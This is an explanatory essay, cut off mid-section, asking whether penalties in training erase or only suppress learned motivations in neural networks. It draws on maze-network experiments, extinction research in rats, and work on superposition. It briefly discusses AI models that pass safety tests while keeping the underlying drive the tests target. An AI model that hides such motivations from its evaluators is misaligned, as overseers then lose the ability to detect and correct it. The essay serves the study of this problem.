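# Is there a real difference between removing and suppressing a learned motivation in a neural network?

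## What is being asked when we ask whether a penalty removed a motivation?

When a neural network stops doing something because training penalised it, whatever produced the behaviour may have been removed, meaning it is no longer in the network. It may instead have been suppressed, meaning it is still there but something else holds it back, so that a little more training or an unusual input brings the behaviour out again.

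The difference matters to people who build AI systems because behaviour is mostly what they can see. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a 2026 forum post, argues that very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use, depending on what motivated it. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations*, another 2026 post, describes a case in which training improves a model's results on safety tests "without changing underlying motivations", so the model passes while keeping the drive that the tests were meant to catch. This is a concern rather than a finding, and judging whether it makes sense requires a rough idea of what is inside a network and what a penalty does to it.

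A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers that are set by training and stay fixed while the network runs. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for each input, layer by layer. The networks discussed here output a score, called a logit, for each available action, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. The resulting mapping from situations to action probabilities is the network's policy. The actions are moves in a game or, in a language model, tokens, the word fragments that the model produces one at a time.

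In reinforcement learning, the network acts, a person or program scores the result with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded actions more likely. A penalty is a negative reward, or a term in the training loss that has the same effect. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a smaller and narrower dataset. Developers usually try to get rid of unwanted behaviour at this stage.

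### Behaviour, capability, representation, motivation

Nothing in that vocabulary refers to wanting, but a small network that looks for cheese can help introduce the idea. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the internals of a network of 3.5 million weights that Langosco and colleagues had trained to solve mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes ignores it and heads for the top-right corner.

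The network's behaviour is the route it takes. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes containing a fork, with the cheese one way and the corner the other. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used only three distances (corner to cheese, and fork to cheese measured in two ways) was right 82.4% of the time. The improvement is modest, but it shows that the choice depends on the maze.

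Capability is what a model can do when something induces it to, whether or not it tends to. The maze network can reach either target, regardless of which one it usually picks. Language models also have abilities they don't reliably use. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, took failed solutions to maths problems from two language models, went back to a point where the model had been confident, and inserted a short cue telling it to reconsider the step. Accuracy from that point rose from 15.9% to 25.8% in the smaller model and from 10.5% to 17.4% in the larger. This shows that a model's usual behaviour can understate its skill, though the result has no bearing on motives.

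A representation is a pattern of internal activity that carries information about something and that later computation can use. The maze network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 that track the position of the cheese. Researchers more often use a probe, a small separate predictor trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

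To test whether the network uses the 11 channels, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in them with ones from a different maze. The swap changed the most probable move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the route mainly through the position of the cheese, though evidently not only through that.

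A motivation is an internal state or computation that pushes the policy towards some outcome across many situations. This excludes some causes of behaviour, such as a wall that makes the agent turn left. The best evidence that the maze network has something of this sort comes from editing a single activation. Mini and colleagues set one of the 32,768 activations to +5.5 without changing any weights, and the agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the matching part of the maze. This control was only partial, as some squares stayed out of reach. On a score for how probable the direct route to a square is, editing one channel averaged 0.647 and editing all 11 averaged 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, which suggests that the network also has cheese-seeking machinery outside those channels.

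In an experiment the study did not run, a developer could fine-tune the network with a penalty every time the agent reaches the cheese, until it never does. The 11 channels may have stopped tracking the cheese, or they may track it exactly as before while the later layers no longer turn its position into a pull. The pull may also survive but be outweighed by a newly learned push in the other direction. Or the network may just have become worse at mazes. The agent doesn't reach the cheese in any of these cases. The pull has been suppressed if it survives but is outweighed, and removed if it no longer exists, even if the channels still track the cheese.

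Watching the agent during training won't settle which it is. *The behavioral selection model* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats motivations as cognitive patterns that training selects through the behaviour they cause, so several quite different motivations can fit the same rewarded behaviour equally well. While the cheese sat in the top right, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" earned nearly the same reward, so training did little to favour one over the other, and the network learned some of each.

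### What one penalised step does

Take a policy with three actions and equal logits of 0, so that each action has probability 1/3. The network samples the first action and receives a reward of −1. The policy gradient, the standard update in this kind of training, changes the logits by

$$\Delta z = \eta R\,(e_a - p)$$

where η is the step size, R the reward, p the list of current probabilities, and e_a a list with a 1 for the sampled action and 0 for the others. With a step size of 0.3, the sampled action's logit changes by 0.3 × (−1) × (1 − 1/3) = −0.2. Each of the other two changes by 0.3 × (−1) × (0 − 1/3) = +0.1. The logits are now −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.27, 0.365 and 0.365.

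(In practice R is usually the reward minus the average over a batch of attempts, often rescaled as well. A merely below-average result therefore works as a penalty too.)

The penalised action became less likely and the others became more likely. When the other actions start with unequal probabilities, they gain unequal amounts. If the probabilities had been 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same penalty on the first action would have left about 0.552, 0.341 and 0.107, and about 85% of the lost probability would have gone to the runner-up. Yeo and colleagues proved that, in general, a single step always lowers the penalised token's probability, and that a stronger penalty never makes the distribution over the alternatives more even. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) similarly shows that when a few options hold nearly all the probability,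 most of what the penalised option loses goes to the rest of those few.

So a penalty on its own mostly promotes what the model was already inclined to do next. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, saw this on a larger scale when they trained two language models on maths problems using only the wrong answers, each with a reward of −1. The models got better. One of them can work with or without a visible stretch of reasoning, and penalties alone brought its accuracy in the plain mode to 94.0% on a standard test, against the 94.5% it already managed in the reasoning mode. Zhu and colleagues read this as refining knowledge the model had, not as teaching it new behaviour. Again, the result is about a skill. (Their update carries an extra factor, the probability of the sampled token, so in the three-action example each change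 would be a third as large, and the push weakens as the token gets rarer.)

All of this happens at the output, but the training algorithm changes the weights, each in proportion to how much a small change to it would have affected the result on that input. Removing a motivation can therefore differ from suppressing it, as a toy calculation shows.

Suppose the logit for stepping towards the cheese is the sum of two terms: a "cheese ahead" activation of 1 times a weight of 1, and a "near the outer wall" activation of 2 times a weight of 0. The logit starts at 1, and the wall has no effect on it. Penalties then bring the logit down to 0. Gradient steps change each weight in proportion to its activation, so the cheese weight falls to 0.8 and the wall weight falls to −0.4. The logit is now 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and the agent no longer prefers the cheese.

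But the pull towards cheese still has four fifths of its strength. In the middle of the maze, where the wall activation is 0, the logit is 0.8. If all the training had taken place there, the whole reduction would have come from the cheese weight, which would have ended at 0. The same penalty would have produced the same visible result in training, but it would have removed the motivation instead of suppressing it. The only difference between the two cases is whether the wall activation was also present during training.

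Real networks have many layers and millions of weights, so the change won't divide this neatly. But the update still lowers an output through whatever weight changes the gradient gives, and nothing in the formula requires those changes to delete the motivation.

### Shards and potions

To tell whether a penalty removed a motivation, it would help to know what a motivation looks like in a trained network. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, is the most explicit attempt at an answer, though they started with people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, defines shards as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by reinforcement events. For example, when a friend smiles, the brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, so they weigh a bit more in similar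 situations.

Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, carries the idea over to artificial networks. Shards there are subcircuits that fire when certain inputs are present and steer behaviour, and reward strengthens or weakens them. The simplest is close to a reflex, such as a baby's habit of reaching for red discs after one of them turned out to be a lollipop. Bigger ones form when small ones chain together. On this account a motivation is a computation that past reinforcement built and that present context switches on. (A bare reflex would be too narrow to count as a motivation in the sense used above.)

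It is unclear how much of this is true. Udell guessed that the attempt would probably not work, and critics complained that nobody had a procedure for finding the shards in a given network. The maze network, with its two context-dependent targets, is decent evidence in favour, though Turner is also an author of that study and one small network is limited evidence. Still, the theory is specific enough to give removal and suppression distinct meanings, and a thought experiment from an online forum discussion of it illustrates the difference.

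An agent plays a game that rewards it for jumping high. Once it is fairly good, green potions appear. A green potion weakens the agent's jump but multiplies its reward by enough that drinking it increases the total. So when the agent tries one, training reinforces the drinking. The forum contributor guessed, without testing it, that the agent would avoid green potions anyway, because by then it would have a strong learned aversion to anything that weakens its jump. Once it connected green potions with weak jumps, that aversion would outweigh the new drinking habit. The outcome may depend on how quickly the agent makes this connection, since every drink before then strengthens the habit.

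Red potions, by contrast, strengthen the jump but cut the reward by enough that drinking them is a net loss. What the agent has already learned favors drinking them, so it does so repeatedly. Each time, the result is worse than it would otherwise have been, and reinforcement eventually wears the habit away.

The agent stops drinking in both cases, so a count of potions per game would be zero either way. The difference shows only when something else changes. If green potions stopped weakening the jump, the aversion would have nothing to act on and the habit could return immediately. According to the contributor, no habit should be left to return after the red potions. That is less certain than it looks, because by the toy example's arithmetic, repeated losses could just as well build an aversion to red potions while leaving the liking largely intact, which would make the red case suppression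 too.

The motivation that holds back the green-potion habit is also learned. It has its own strength and triggers, and later training can weaken it like any other. Udell gives the human example of a person who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. A coalition of shards keeps an "alcoholic shard" in check by avoiding anything to do with alcohol, but when a drink turns up, the alcoholic shard activates and takes over. This kind of suppression lasts only as long as the suppressing motivations can control what the agent encounters. It also protects the habit from further penalties, because training penalizes the habit only when it activates.

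### Two doubts

A motivation may not be a separate item that can be present or absent, as the discussion so far has assumed. Udell allows that shards may share their feature detectors or have their own, and the theory doesn't specify how much they share. The rival view is that the network is one big circuit, and every reward slightly changes all the weights and therefore the probability of every behaviour. Networks can also store more features than they have dimensions, so that features overlap. In the maze network, the pull towards the cheese and the pull towards the corner presumably both rely on the same machinery for getting around walls. If most of what produces an unwanted behaviour also produces wanted ones, it is unclear which weights would have to change for the motivation to count as removed, or whether any definite set of weights corresponds to it.

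The other doubt concerns avoidance. Udell points out that a shard needs feature detection for whatever activates it, so an agent that steers around red potions has to be able to recognise them. An agent that has merely lost its habit can treat a red potion like a floor tile, which may be good enough for a game. But a language model that is supposed to refuse certain requests has to tell them from harmless ones. Using a probe to find the forbidden thing represented inside such a model therefore doesn't show that a motivation has been suppressed, since a model with no inclination to comply would need the same representation in order to refuse. And if the model uses the same internal pattern to recognise the behaviour and to produce it, deleting that pattern would remove its means of avoiding the behaviour as well as its means of producing it.

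## How did researchers on animal learning tell erasing from suppressing?

Psychologists faced this question in animals long before anyone trained a deep network, and they had less evidence because they couldn't measure the connections in an animal's brain the way researchers can read a network's weights. Early in the twentieth century, Ivan Pavlov taught dogs to salivate at a signal by following it with food. When he kept giving the signal without the food, the salivation faded, which psychologists call extinction. Most of the later experiments use fear. A rat hears a tone and gets a brief shock to the feet, and after a few repetitions it freezes when the tone starts. If the tone keeps coming without the shock, the rat gradually stops freezing. These experiments record behaviour, but fear is closer to a motivation than most of what researchers have tested in networks.

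After extinction, a rat that used to freeze at a tone looks like a rat that never learned to fear it. As Dunsmoor, Niv and colleagues recount in *Rethinking Extinction* (2015), Pavlov thought that extinction disrupts the learned response without destroying it, because the response tended to come back over time.

### One number or two

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for this kind of learning. In its simplest form, the rat's memory of the tone is a single number V, the strength with which the tone predicts the shock, and each trial changes it by

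$$V \leftarrow V + \lambda\,(y - V)$$

where y is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the learning rate. The difference y − V is the prediction error, meaning how far the outcome departed from what the rat expected. With a learning rate of 0.3, three shocks take V from 0 to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66. When the shocks stop, V falls to 0.46 and then 0.32, and after ten more trials it is below 0.01.

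In the model, the rat's whole memory of the tone is one number, V. Once V has returned to its starting value of 0, the rat is identical to an untrained one, so extinction has completely removed the memory. Researchers now widely reject the idea that extinction works this way, according to *The computational nature of memory modification*.

In the rival account, the tone still predicts the shock with a strength of about 0.66, but extinction has added a second, inhibitory association of about −0.66. The two cancel only where the inhibitor is present.

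One equation can produce both erasure and suppression. Rescorla and Wagner's full rule adds up the strengths of all the cues present, including the chamber, and changes each strength in proportion to the shared error. Suppose the tone has reached 0.66 and extinction takes place in a new chamber with a strength of 0. On the first trial without a shock, the error is −0.66, so the tone and the chamber each lose 0.20, leaving them at 0.46 and −0.20. The next error is only −0.26, and they move to 0.38 and −0.28. They settle at 0.33 and −0.33. The rat shows no fear in that chamber, but the tone keeps half of its original strength, so the rat still fears it elsewhere. The maze agent's penalties were split in the same way between the cheese weight and the wall weight.

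Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, point out that the 1972 paper included a context cue, and that the rule gives pure unlearning only if the modeller leaves that cue out. Their version also stops the total prediction from going below zero, because a shock can't be negative. This makes the inhibition last. While the rat sits in the chamber between tones, the model predicts no shock, none comes, and the chamber's strength stays at −0.33.

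An inhibitory chamber can't be the full explanation, though. In one experiment that Paskewitz and colleagues discuss, rats learned to fear two signals, and each signal then underwent extinction in a different chamber. When the experimenters swapped the signals between the chambers, the rats showed more fear than rats tested without the swap. If only the chambers inhibited fear, the swap should have made no difference, because both chambers should have become equally inhibitory. The rats had apparently learned something about each signal in its particular place. To reproduce the result, the model needs extra features for such combinations.

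### Four ways to bring a fear back

Both accounts predict that the rat will be calm at the end of extinction, so experimenters had to change something afterwards to tell the accounts apart. Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, reviews four such changes. If extinction had returned V to zero, none of them should have produced the old response more easily than in an untrained animal.

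The simplest test is to wait. In one experiment, Bouton and a colleague paired a tone with shock and then with food until the food response had replaced the fear. When they tested the tone 28 days later, the fear had returned. Bouton thinks this happens because the animal fails to retrieve what it learned more recently. The fear may have regrown instead, but there is good evidence for his explanation. His laboratory presented a brief cue at various points during extinction, and presenting it again just before the delayed test, as a reminder of extinction, reduced the recovery.

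Another way is to test the animal somewhere other than where it stopped responding. Hans Crombag and Yavin Shaham let rats press a lever for an intravenous mixture of heroin and cocaine for ten sessions, then gave them twenty sessions in which the lever did nothing, some in the original chamber and others in a different one. They then tested all the rats in the original chamber, where the lever still did nothing. The rats that had stopped pressing in the other chamber started again, at roughly the rate they had shown when the lever first stopped delivering drugs. Psychologists call this renewal, and the design ABA, after the order of the contexts. Renewal also occurs, more weakly, when the test takes place in a third context, where the animal has had neither kind of session.

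More extinction training doesn't reliably prevent renewal. Bouton cites fear experiments in which renewal appeared after more than 160 extinction trials, and one in which it was as strong after 100 trials as after 20. The length of time a behaviour has been absent is therefore not a reliable measure of whether it has been removed.

The original learning carries over to new places much better than extinction does. Crombag and Shaham's rats pressed just as fast when extinction began in the unfamiliar chamber as in the familiar one. Inhibition can also carry over well if rats learn from the outset that a signal means safety. Bouton concludes that extinction depends on context because it is the second thing the animal learns about the signal, and that the animal stores it as an exception to a rule. If something like this is true of networks, it would count against penalties applied late in training,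 since they also come second. But this is an analogy, and only experiments on networks can test it.

A reminder of the shock can also bring a fear back. In one experiment in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013), eight rats had three pairings of tone and shock, and the next day heard the tone 24 times without shock. During the last four tones they froze 13% of the time. A day later they received two shocks with no tone, and the day after that they froze 54% of the time when the tone played. Some of this may have been fear of the chamber, because the rats showed signs of it before the tone began. Bouton's experiments confirm that the reminder works mainly when the shock is given in the chamber used for the test. But fear of the chamber has far less effect on the response to a signal that never went through extinction, so it doesn't simply add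 to the fear the tone causes.

The last method is to train the animal again and see how fast it learns. Napier and colleagues taught rabbits to blink at a signal, extinguished the blink, and then resumed the training. These rabbits relearned significantly faster than rabbits new to the signal learned. Researchers make the same comparison in relearning tests on networks, where the control is a network that was never trained to have the motivation.

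However, slow relearning does not prove erasure, because the original tendency can be fully intact but strongly suppressed. Bouton describes fear and taste-aversion experiments in which animals relearned more slowly than they had first learned, especially after many extinction trials. In one of these experiments, other evidence showed that the original learning had survived, and relearning was less slow when the experimenters moved the animals to a different context. The extinction memory interferes with relearning while the surroundings continue to evoke it.

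### Punishment

In all these experiments, the shock or the reward stops coming. A penalty is more like punishment, in which the response itself has an unpleasant result. B. F. Skinner tested punishment in 1938 by training rats to press a lever for food and then cutting off the food. For some of the rats, the lever also slapped their paws during the first few minutes. They pressed less while the slapping lasted but caught up later, and after two days they had pressed about as many times in total as the unslapped rats. William Estes found much the same with electric shocks in 1944. They took this to mean that punishment suppressed the response without reducing the stock of responses behind it.

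Counting total responses was clever because it detects a tendency that punishment has only postponed. But later experimenters found that severe shocks reduced responding lastingly, so the result doesn't always hold. A slapped rat is also not a close match for a penalised network, because the slap presumably frightens the rat, which can stop it from doing much of anything, whereas a penalty in training only changes the network's weights directly.

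### When surprise decides

Extinction usually leaves the old memory intact, even though the trials without shock are evidence against it. In 2010 Samuel Gershman, David Blei and Yael Niv suggested an explanation that allows for both erasing and suppressing. In their account, an animal groups its experiences by what it takes to be producing them. Each supposed source is called a latent cause because the animal never observes it directly. Roughly, if the current situation resembles those in which an earlier cause was at work, the new experience changes the old association. Otherwise, the animal infers a new cause and starts a new memory, leaving the old one unchanged.

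A large prediction error is a sign that something about the world has changed. If a rat's V has reached 1, stopping the shocks abruptly gives an error of −1, which suggests a new situation. Halving the shock three times before stopping it gives errors of −0.5, −0.25, −0.125 and −0.125, provided that the rat's expectation catches up at each stage. Each of these errors may be too small to suggest a new situation, in which case all of the learning changes the old association.

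In 2013, Gershman and colleagues tested this by making shocks rarer instead of weaker. All the rats heard 24 tones during extinction. One group received no shocks. The gradual group received shocks on tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the gaps between shocks grew. A control group received the same number of shocks, but on tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so the gaps shrank. No group received shocks on the last nine tones.

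| Extinction schedule | Freezing at end of extinction | Freezing after two reminder shocks |
|---|---|---|
| No shocks | 13% | 54% |
| Shocks increasingly rare | 26% | 32% |
| Shocks increasingly frequent | 23% | 56% |

If anything, the gradual group was the most afraid at the end of extinction, but it was clearly the least afraid after the reminder. Other rats were tested thirty days after extinction instead, and the differences were smaller. The gradual group froze for 22% of the time, compared with 28% for the rats that had no shocks in extinction and 34% for the control group. On the day after extinction, the rats that had no shocks in extinction had frozen least, so a developer who compared the two treatments only then would have chosen the one that worked less well later. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Corrigendum*, later removed one rat that had no data for the thirty-day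 test, and the main result held.

Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, ran a larger test, this time with weaker shocks. After conditioning at 0.8 milliamps, the gradual group received shocks of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 milliamps on successive days, then tones alone. The standard group went straight to tones alone. Two weeks after extinction ended, the gradual group froze less than the standard group.

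The follow-up experiments mostly tried to rule out other explanations, and their results were less clear. In the second, gradual extinction made no significant difference after a two-week wait but did protect against relapse after a reminder shock. In the third, rats that had the same weak shocks in scrambled order relapsed after the reminder as much as standard rats, so exposure to weak shocks wasn't enough to protect them. In the fourth, dropping the shock directly to 0.1 milliamps didn't prevent fear from recovering over time. It should have if gradual extinction simply taught rats that shocks are mild, but the difference after a reminder wasn't significant in that experiment. When all six experiments were pooled, the 46 rats given gradual extinction froze clearly less after the wait than the 47 given standard extinction.

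The last two experiments are arguably the most informative. When conditioning took place in a different chamber from extinction, or three weeks before it, the gradual treatment led to more recovery over time than the standard one. Under the particular latent-cause model that Kennedy and colleagues were testing, neither change should have mattered. The broader latent-cause idea can accommodate both results, because a new place or a long gap also makes a situation look new, but the idea is harder to refute if many kinds of novelty count as surprise.

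The journal eLife published mostly favourable reviews alongside *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*. One reviewer noted that the effects on relapse were somewhat inconsistent between experiments. Another wanted independent evidence that a weakened shock produces a smaller prediction error than no shock, and direct evidence that the 0.1-milliamp treatment made rats take shocks less seriously. Kennedy and colleagues replied that the usual way of measuring the error requires giving both treatments to the same animal, and that the theory wouldn't predict the effect in such a design. This is a reasonable answer, but the prediction error that is supposed to explain the results remains unmeasured.

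Gershman and colleagues also mention older, conflicting evidence from a study of rabbits. Gradually weakening the unpleasant stimulus reduced the rabbits' response, but it recovered between sessions. They suggest a steady reduction in intensity may not feel steady to the animal.

Even if gradual extinction works, it isn't clear that it erases the fear memory. Kennedy and colleagues say that it puts the two experiences into the same memory state, where learning about the tone alone interferes more effectively with retrieving the fear. If so, the fear memory might still exist but be harder to retrieve.

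### When nothing comes back

Dunsmoor and colleagues note that recovery after ordinary extinction is rarely complete, which could mean that extinction erases part of the memory or that it strongly inhibits the memory. They say no positive sign of erasure exists that could show which is true. They also doubt that the memory is a single thing to erase. A rat's memory of a tone and a shock has sensory, emotional and temporal parts, and extinction might erase one, inhibit another and leave a third unchanged. An experimenter who measures only freezing would learn about the emotional part at best.

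Researchers on amnesia had argued over a similar problem for decades when Larry Squire reviewed the debate in 2006. If an animal gets a drug just after training that blocks protein synthesis, it often behaves the next day as if it had never been trained. The storage view is that the drug prevented a lasting memory from forming, while the retrieval view is that the memory exists but the animal can't retrieve it. Later recovery of the memory would favour the retrieval view, but a lack of recovery doesn't establish the storage view, because the experimenter may not have found the right reminder. Oliver Hardt, Szu-Han Wang and Karim Nader made this point in 2009, arguing that failed recall is not positive evidence that a memory doesn't exist.

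In 2015 Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues found a more direct reminder. They labelled the brain cells that were active while mice learned to fear a chamber, so that light could switch those cells on later, and then gave the mice the amnesia drug. The next day the mice showed little fear in the chamber. When the researchers shone light on the labelled cells, the mice froze. The connections onto those cells lacked the strengthening that usually accompanies a lasting memory, so an observer who looked for it inside the brain would have reached the same wrong answer as one who watched the behaviour. (Light is an artificial trigger, and the result doesn't show that the mice could ever have recovered the memory unaided.)

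If a fear comes back more easily than it could be learned from scratch, it has survived in some form. If it doesn't come back, that is evidence of removal only to the extent that the attempts to revive it were good.

### Renewal without an animal

Walther, Diekmann and colleagues (2021), in *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, found that artificial agents can show renewal too. They used reinforcement learning and deep neural networks to train agents to navigate a virtual environment from camera images alone. The agents had no built-in representation of context and received no signal when it changed. Agents with intact memory learned to represent the contexts differently and showed ABA renewal, but agents with impaired memory did not.

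A 2025 follow-up, *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, put a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. For 200 trials under white light, the agent found a reward in the left arm, and it soon learned to go there directly. The light then turned blue and the reward disappeared. The agent's preference for the left arm persisted briefly, then faded until it chose both arms equally. As in the rats, the preference came back when the white light returned.

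These results concern behaviour, and the training withdrew a reward instead of adding a penalty. But going left for a reward is at least a simple learned tendency, whereas most evidence on networks is about knowledge. The agents had no separate mechanism for inhibition, yet ordinary training made the loss of the behaviour depend on the colour of the light.

The role of memory in the 2021 study suggests a reason. An agent that keeps learning from stored experiences of the first context while it has new ones in the second must fit both, and the easiest way to do this is to tell the contexts apart. Without stored experiences, new learning can overwrite the old. The absence of renewal in such an agent is consistent with removal, but a return to the first context is only one of the four ways to look for a surviving tendency.

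## Can one tendency be taken out of weights that serve many purposes?

Experimenters who try to bring back a rat's fear assume that the fear is a single thing that either survived extinction or didn't. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that this kind of assumption fails for some neural networks, because no separable part of the network corresponds to any one belief. In such networks, they argued, it makes no sense to ask whether a particular belief played a role on a given occasion. Their main examples are beliefs, but they think the argument extends to desires. If they are right, it may also make no sense to ask whether a penalty removed one particular motivation.

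### Alice's two reasons

Ramsey and colleagues use the name propositional modularity for a cluster of assumptions that people normally make about beliefs and desires: they are separate states, each has a content, and each can cause behaviour while others stay idle. In one of their examples, Alice goes to her office. She wanted to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and either wish could have taken her there. People normally assume that there is a fact about which wish did. Her wish to send e-mail may have played no part that day, even though it would have brought her in if she hadn't wanted to see the assistant. People also assume that beliefs can come and go one at a time, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

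A developer who wants to remove one motivation and leave the rest of a model alone is hoping for something like Henry's nap.

Their counterexample is a network with 16 inputs, four units in the middle and one output, with 73 adjustable numbers in total. They coded 16 short sentences as strings of ones and zeros, some true ("Dogs have fur") and some false ("Fish have legs"). They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly judged "Cats have legs", which was not in the training set. Each answer depends on many weights, all of which also contribute to many other answers, so no identifiable part of the network is its record that dogs have fur.

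They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a conventional database, the extra fact would be stored as an extra entry. The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences could be identified as the fact about fish.

This comparison shows less than it seems to. Two networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights throughout, even when they are trained on identical sentences, so widespread differences don't show what the seventeenth sentence changed. A fairer test would have trained the finished first network a little further on the sentence about fish eggs.

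Ramsey and colleagues considered two things in the network that might count as a separate belief. The first is the pattern of activity in the four middle units when the network receives the sentence. But that pattern lasts only as long as the input does, whereas people go on believing that kangaroos are marsupials for years without thinking about it. The second is the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. But the same weights underlie all of the dispositions, so one can't be active while another is inactive. Penalties have the same problem because they change shared weights.

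They argued that if the human mind works like these networks, then beliefs and desires don't exist, any more than phlogiston does. They took no position on whether the mind does work that way. For an artificial network, the architecture is known, and the open question is whether the storage is really as mixed as it looks. They conceded that a hidden, separable encoding was possible and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument.

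### Three replies

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that such networks have no separable parts for single beliefs but denies that this stops beliefs from being separate causes. She compares them to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. In genetics, the gene is a distinct cause of the disease, even though the chemical structure that makes it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Similarly, a motivation could be a separate cause of what a model does even if it is scattered across millions of weights.

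Egan also points out that forgetting is never as clean as in the story about Henry. If he forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that nobody can reach him by phone. So it would be unreasonable to require that removing a motivation from a network leave everything else unchanged, since forgetting in people wouldn't meet that standard either.

Her argument makes the question meaningful, but it doesn't show that anyone can carry out the removal. She says that adjusting a distributed network's weights can change what it represents, though it may not be obvious how to do this for a particular belief. She cites a very simple network, not yet published at the time, in which Forster and Saidel could add or delete a single distributed representation. Their paper, *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (online since 2008), presents it as a concrete counterexample to the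 1990 argument. A critic can still object that a representation that can be separated out in such a model isn't truly distributed. Success in a very simple network is also weak evidence about large ones.

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a different test, which Stich criticises in *Do True Believers Exist?*: a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. This test doesn't require a separate part for each belief. Stich objects that it fails when either of two beliefs would have been enough. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the morning train no longer runs and that the hotel where the butler claims to have stayed is closed. He uses the fact about the train to infer that the butler is lying.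 Without that belief, he might have reached the same conclusion from the one about the hotel, so the test wrongly implies that the train belief played no part.

Researchers can actually carry out Clark's test on networks, by editing the network or by training a comparable one that never acquired the tendency, but they also face Stich's problem. If the cheese is in the top-right corner of the maze, the pull towards cheese and the pull towards the corner lead the agent to the same square, and deleting either one may leave its route unchanged. The test works only where the two pulls lead to different squares, as in the forked mazes that Mini and colleagues collected. A developer who doesn't know what the competing motivation is won't know which situations to look for.

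Stich later suspected that the claim "beliefs don't exist" is neither true nor false, because nothing determines how wrong a theory must be before the things it names count as unreal. The word "removed" is somewhat vague in the same way, and we can make it exact only for a network where someone knows what every part contributes.

### Sixteen features in four dimensions

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built such a network. By coincidence it also squeezes 16 inputs through four units. Each input stands for a feature that is present 10% of the time, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. The network has to compress the 16 numbers into four and then rebuild them:

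$$h = Ex, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b)$$

Here x is the input, E the encoder's weights, h the four hidden numbers, U the decoder's weights, and b the biases, one constant for each output. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The result is the network's estimate of which features are present and how strongly.

Each feature pushes the hidden numbers in a particular direction. Four dimensions have room for only four directions at right angles to each other, so 16 features have to overlap. This overlap is called superposition, and it works tolerably well when features are rare, because two overlapping features seldom occur together. In the most extreme case, two features, A and B, push in exactly opposite directions along one axis. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so each feature's output responds only to a push in that feature's direction.

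Samanta and colleagues imposed this arrangement on many of their networks, but it can also arise by itself. When they let the encoder learn freely, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs. When the two features never occurred together, the number rose to 116 of 240.

The target in this work is the ability to report a feature, so the results concern information and its use in an output. Nothing in the network resembles a motivation. The setup's advantage is that B's contribution is known exactly, which is not true of any tendency in a language model.

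### The price of deleting a direction

Suppose a developer wants to delete B by editing the hidden numbers, without harming A. The obvious edit is to remove whatever lies along B's direction. If the cosine between A's and B's directions is ρ (0 when they are at right angles, 1 when they coincide), this edit leaves A's contribution with √(1 − ρ²) of its original length. When ρ is 0.9, that is about 44%.

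A cleverer edit can keep A whole, but it has to amplify something. At a cosine of 0.9, A's direction consists of 0.9 of B's direction plus 0.436 of a direction at right angles to it. The edit sends everything along B to zero, so it must rebuild all of A from the 0.436 that is left, which means stretching that part by 1/0.436, or about 2.3. The first proposition in *Hidden, Not Deleted* states this in general. Any linear edit P that removes B and leaves A unchanged must amplify some direction by at least

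$$\|P\| \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

| Cosine between A and B | Minimum amplification |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 7.1 |
| 1 or −1 | impossible |

Amplification is a drawback because the stretched direction also carries parts of other features, along with any noise, and the edit magnifies those too. Clean removal is still possible when two features overlap, but these side effects grow with the overlap. Once the two features share an axis, any linear edit that removes one also removes the other.

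In 30 networks with A and B opposed, A's average squared error was 0.0203 before any edit. Deleting B's direction raised it to 0.0457. Using LEACE instead, an established method that removes all linearly readable information about a label while disturbing the rest as little as possible, raised it to 0.0440. Both edits reduced the detection of B to chance.

### One bias brings B back

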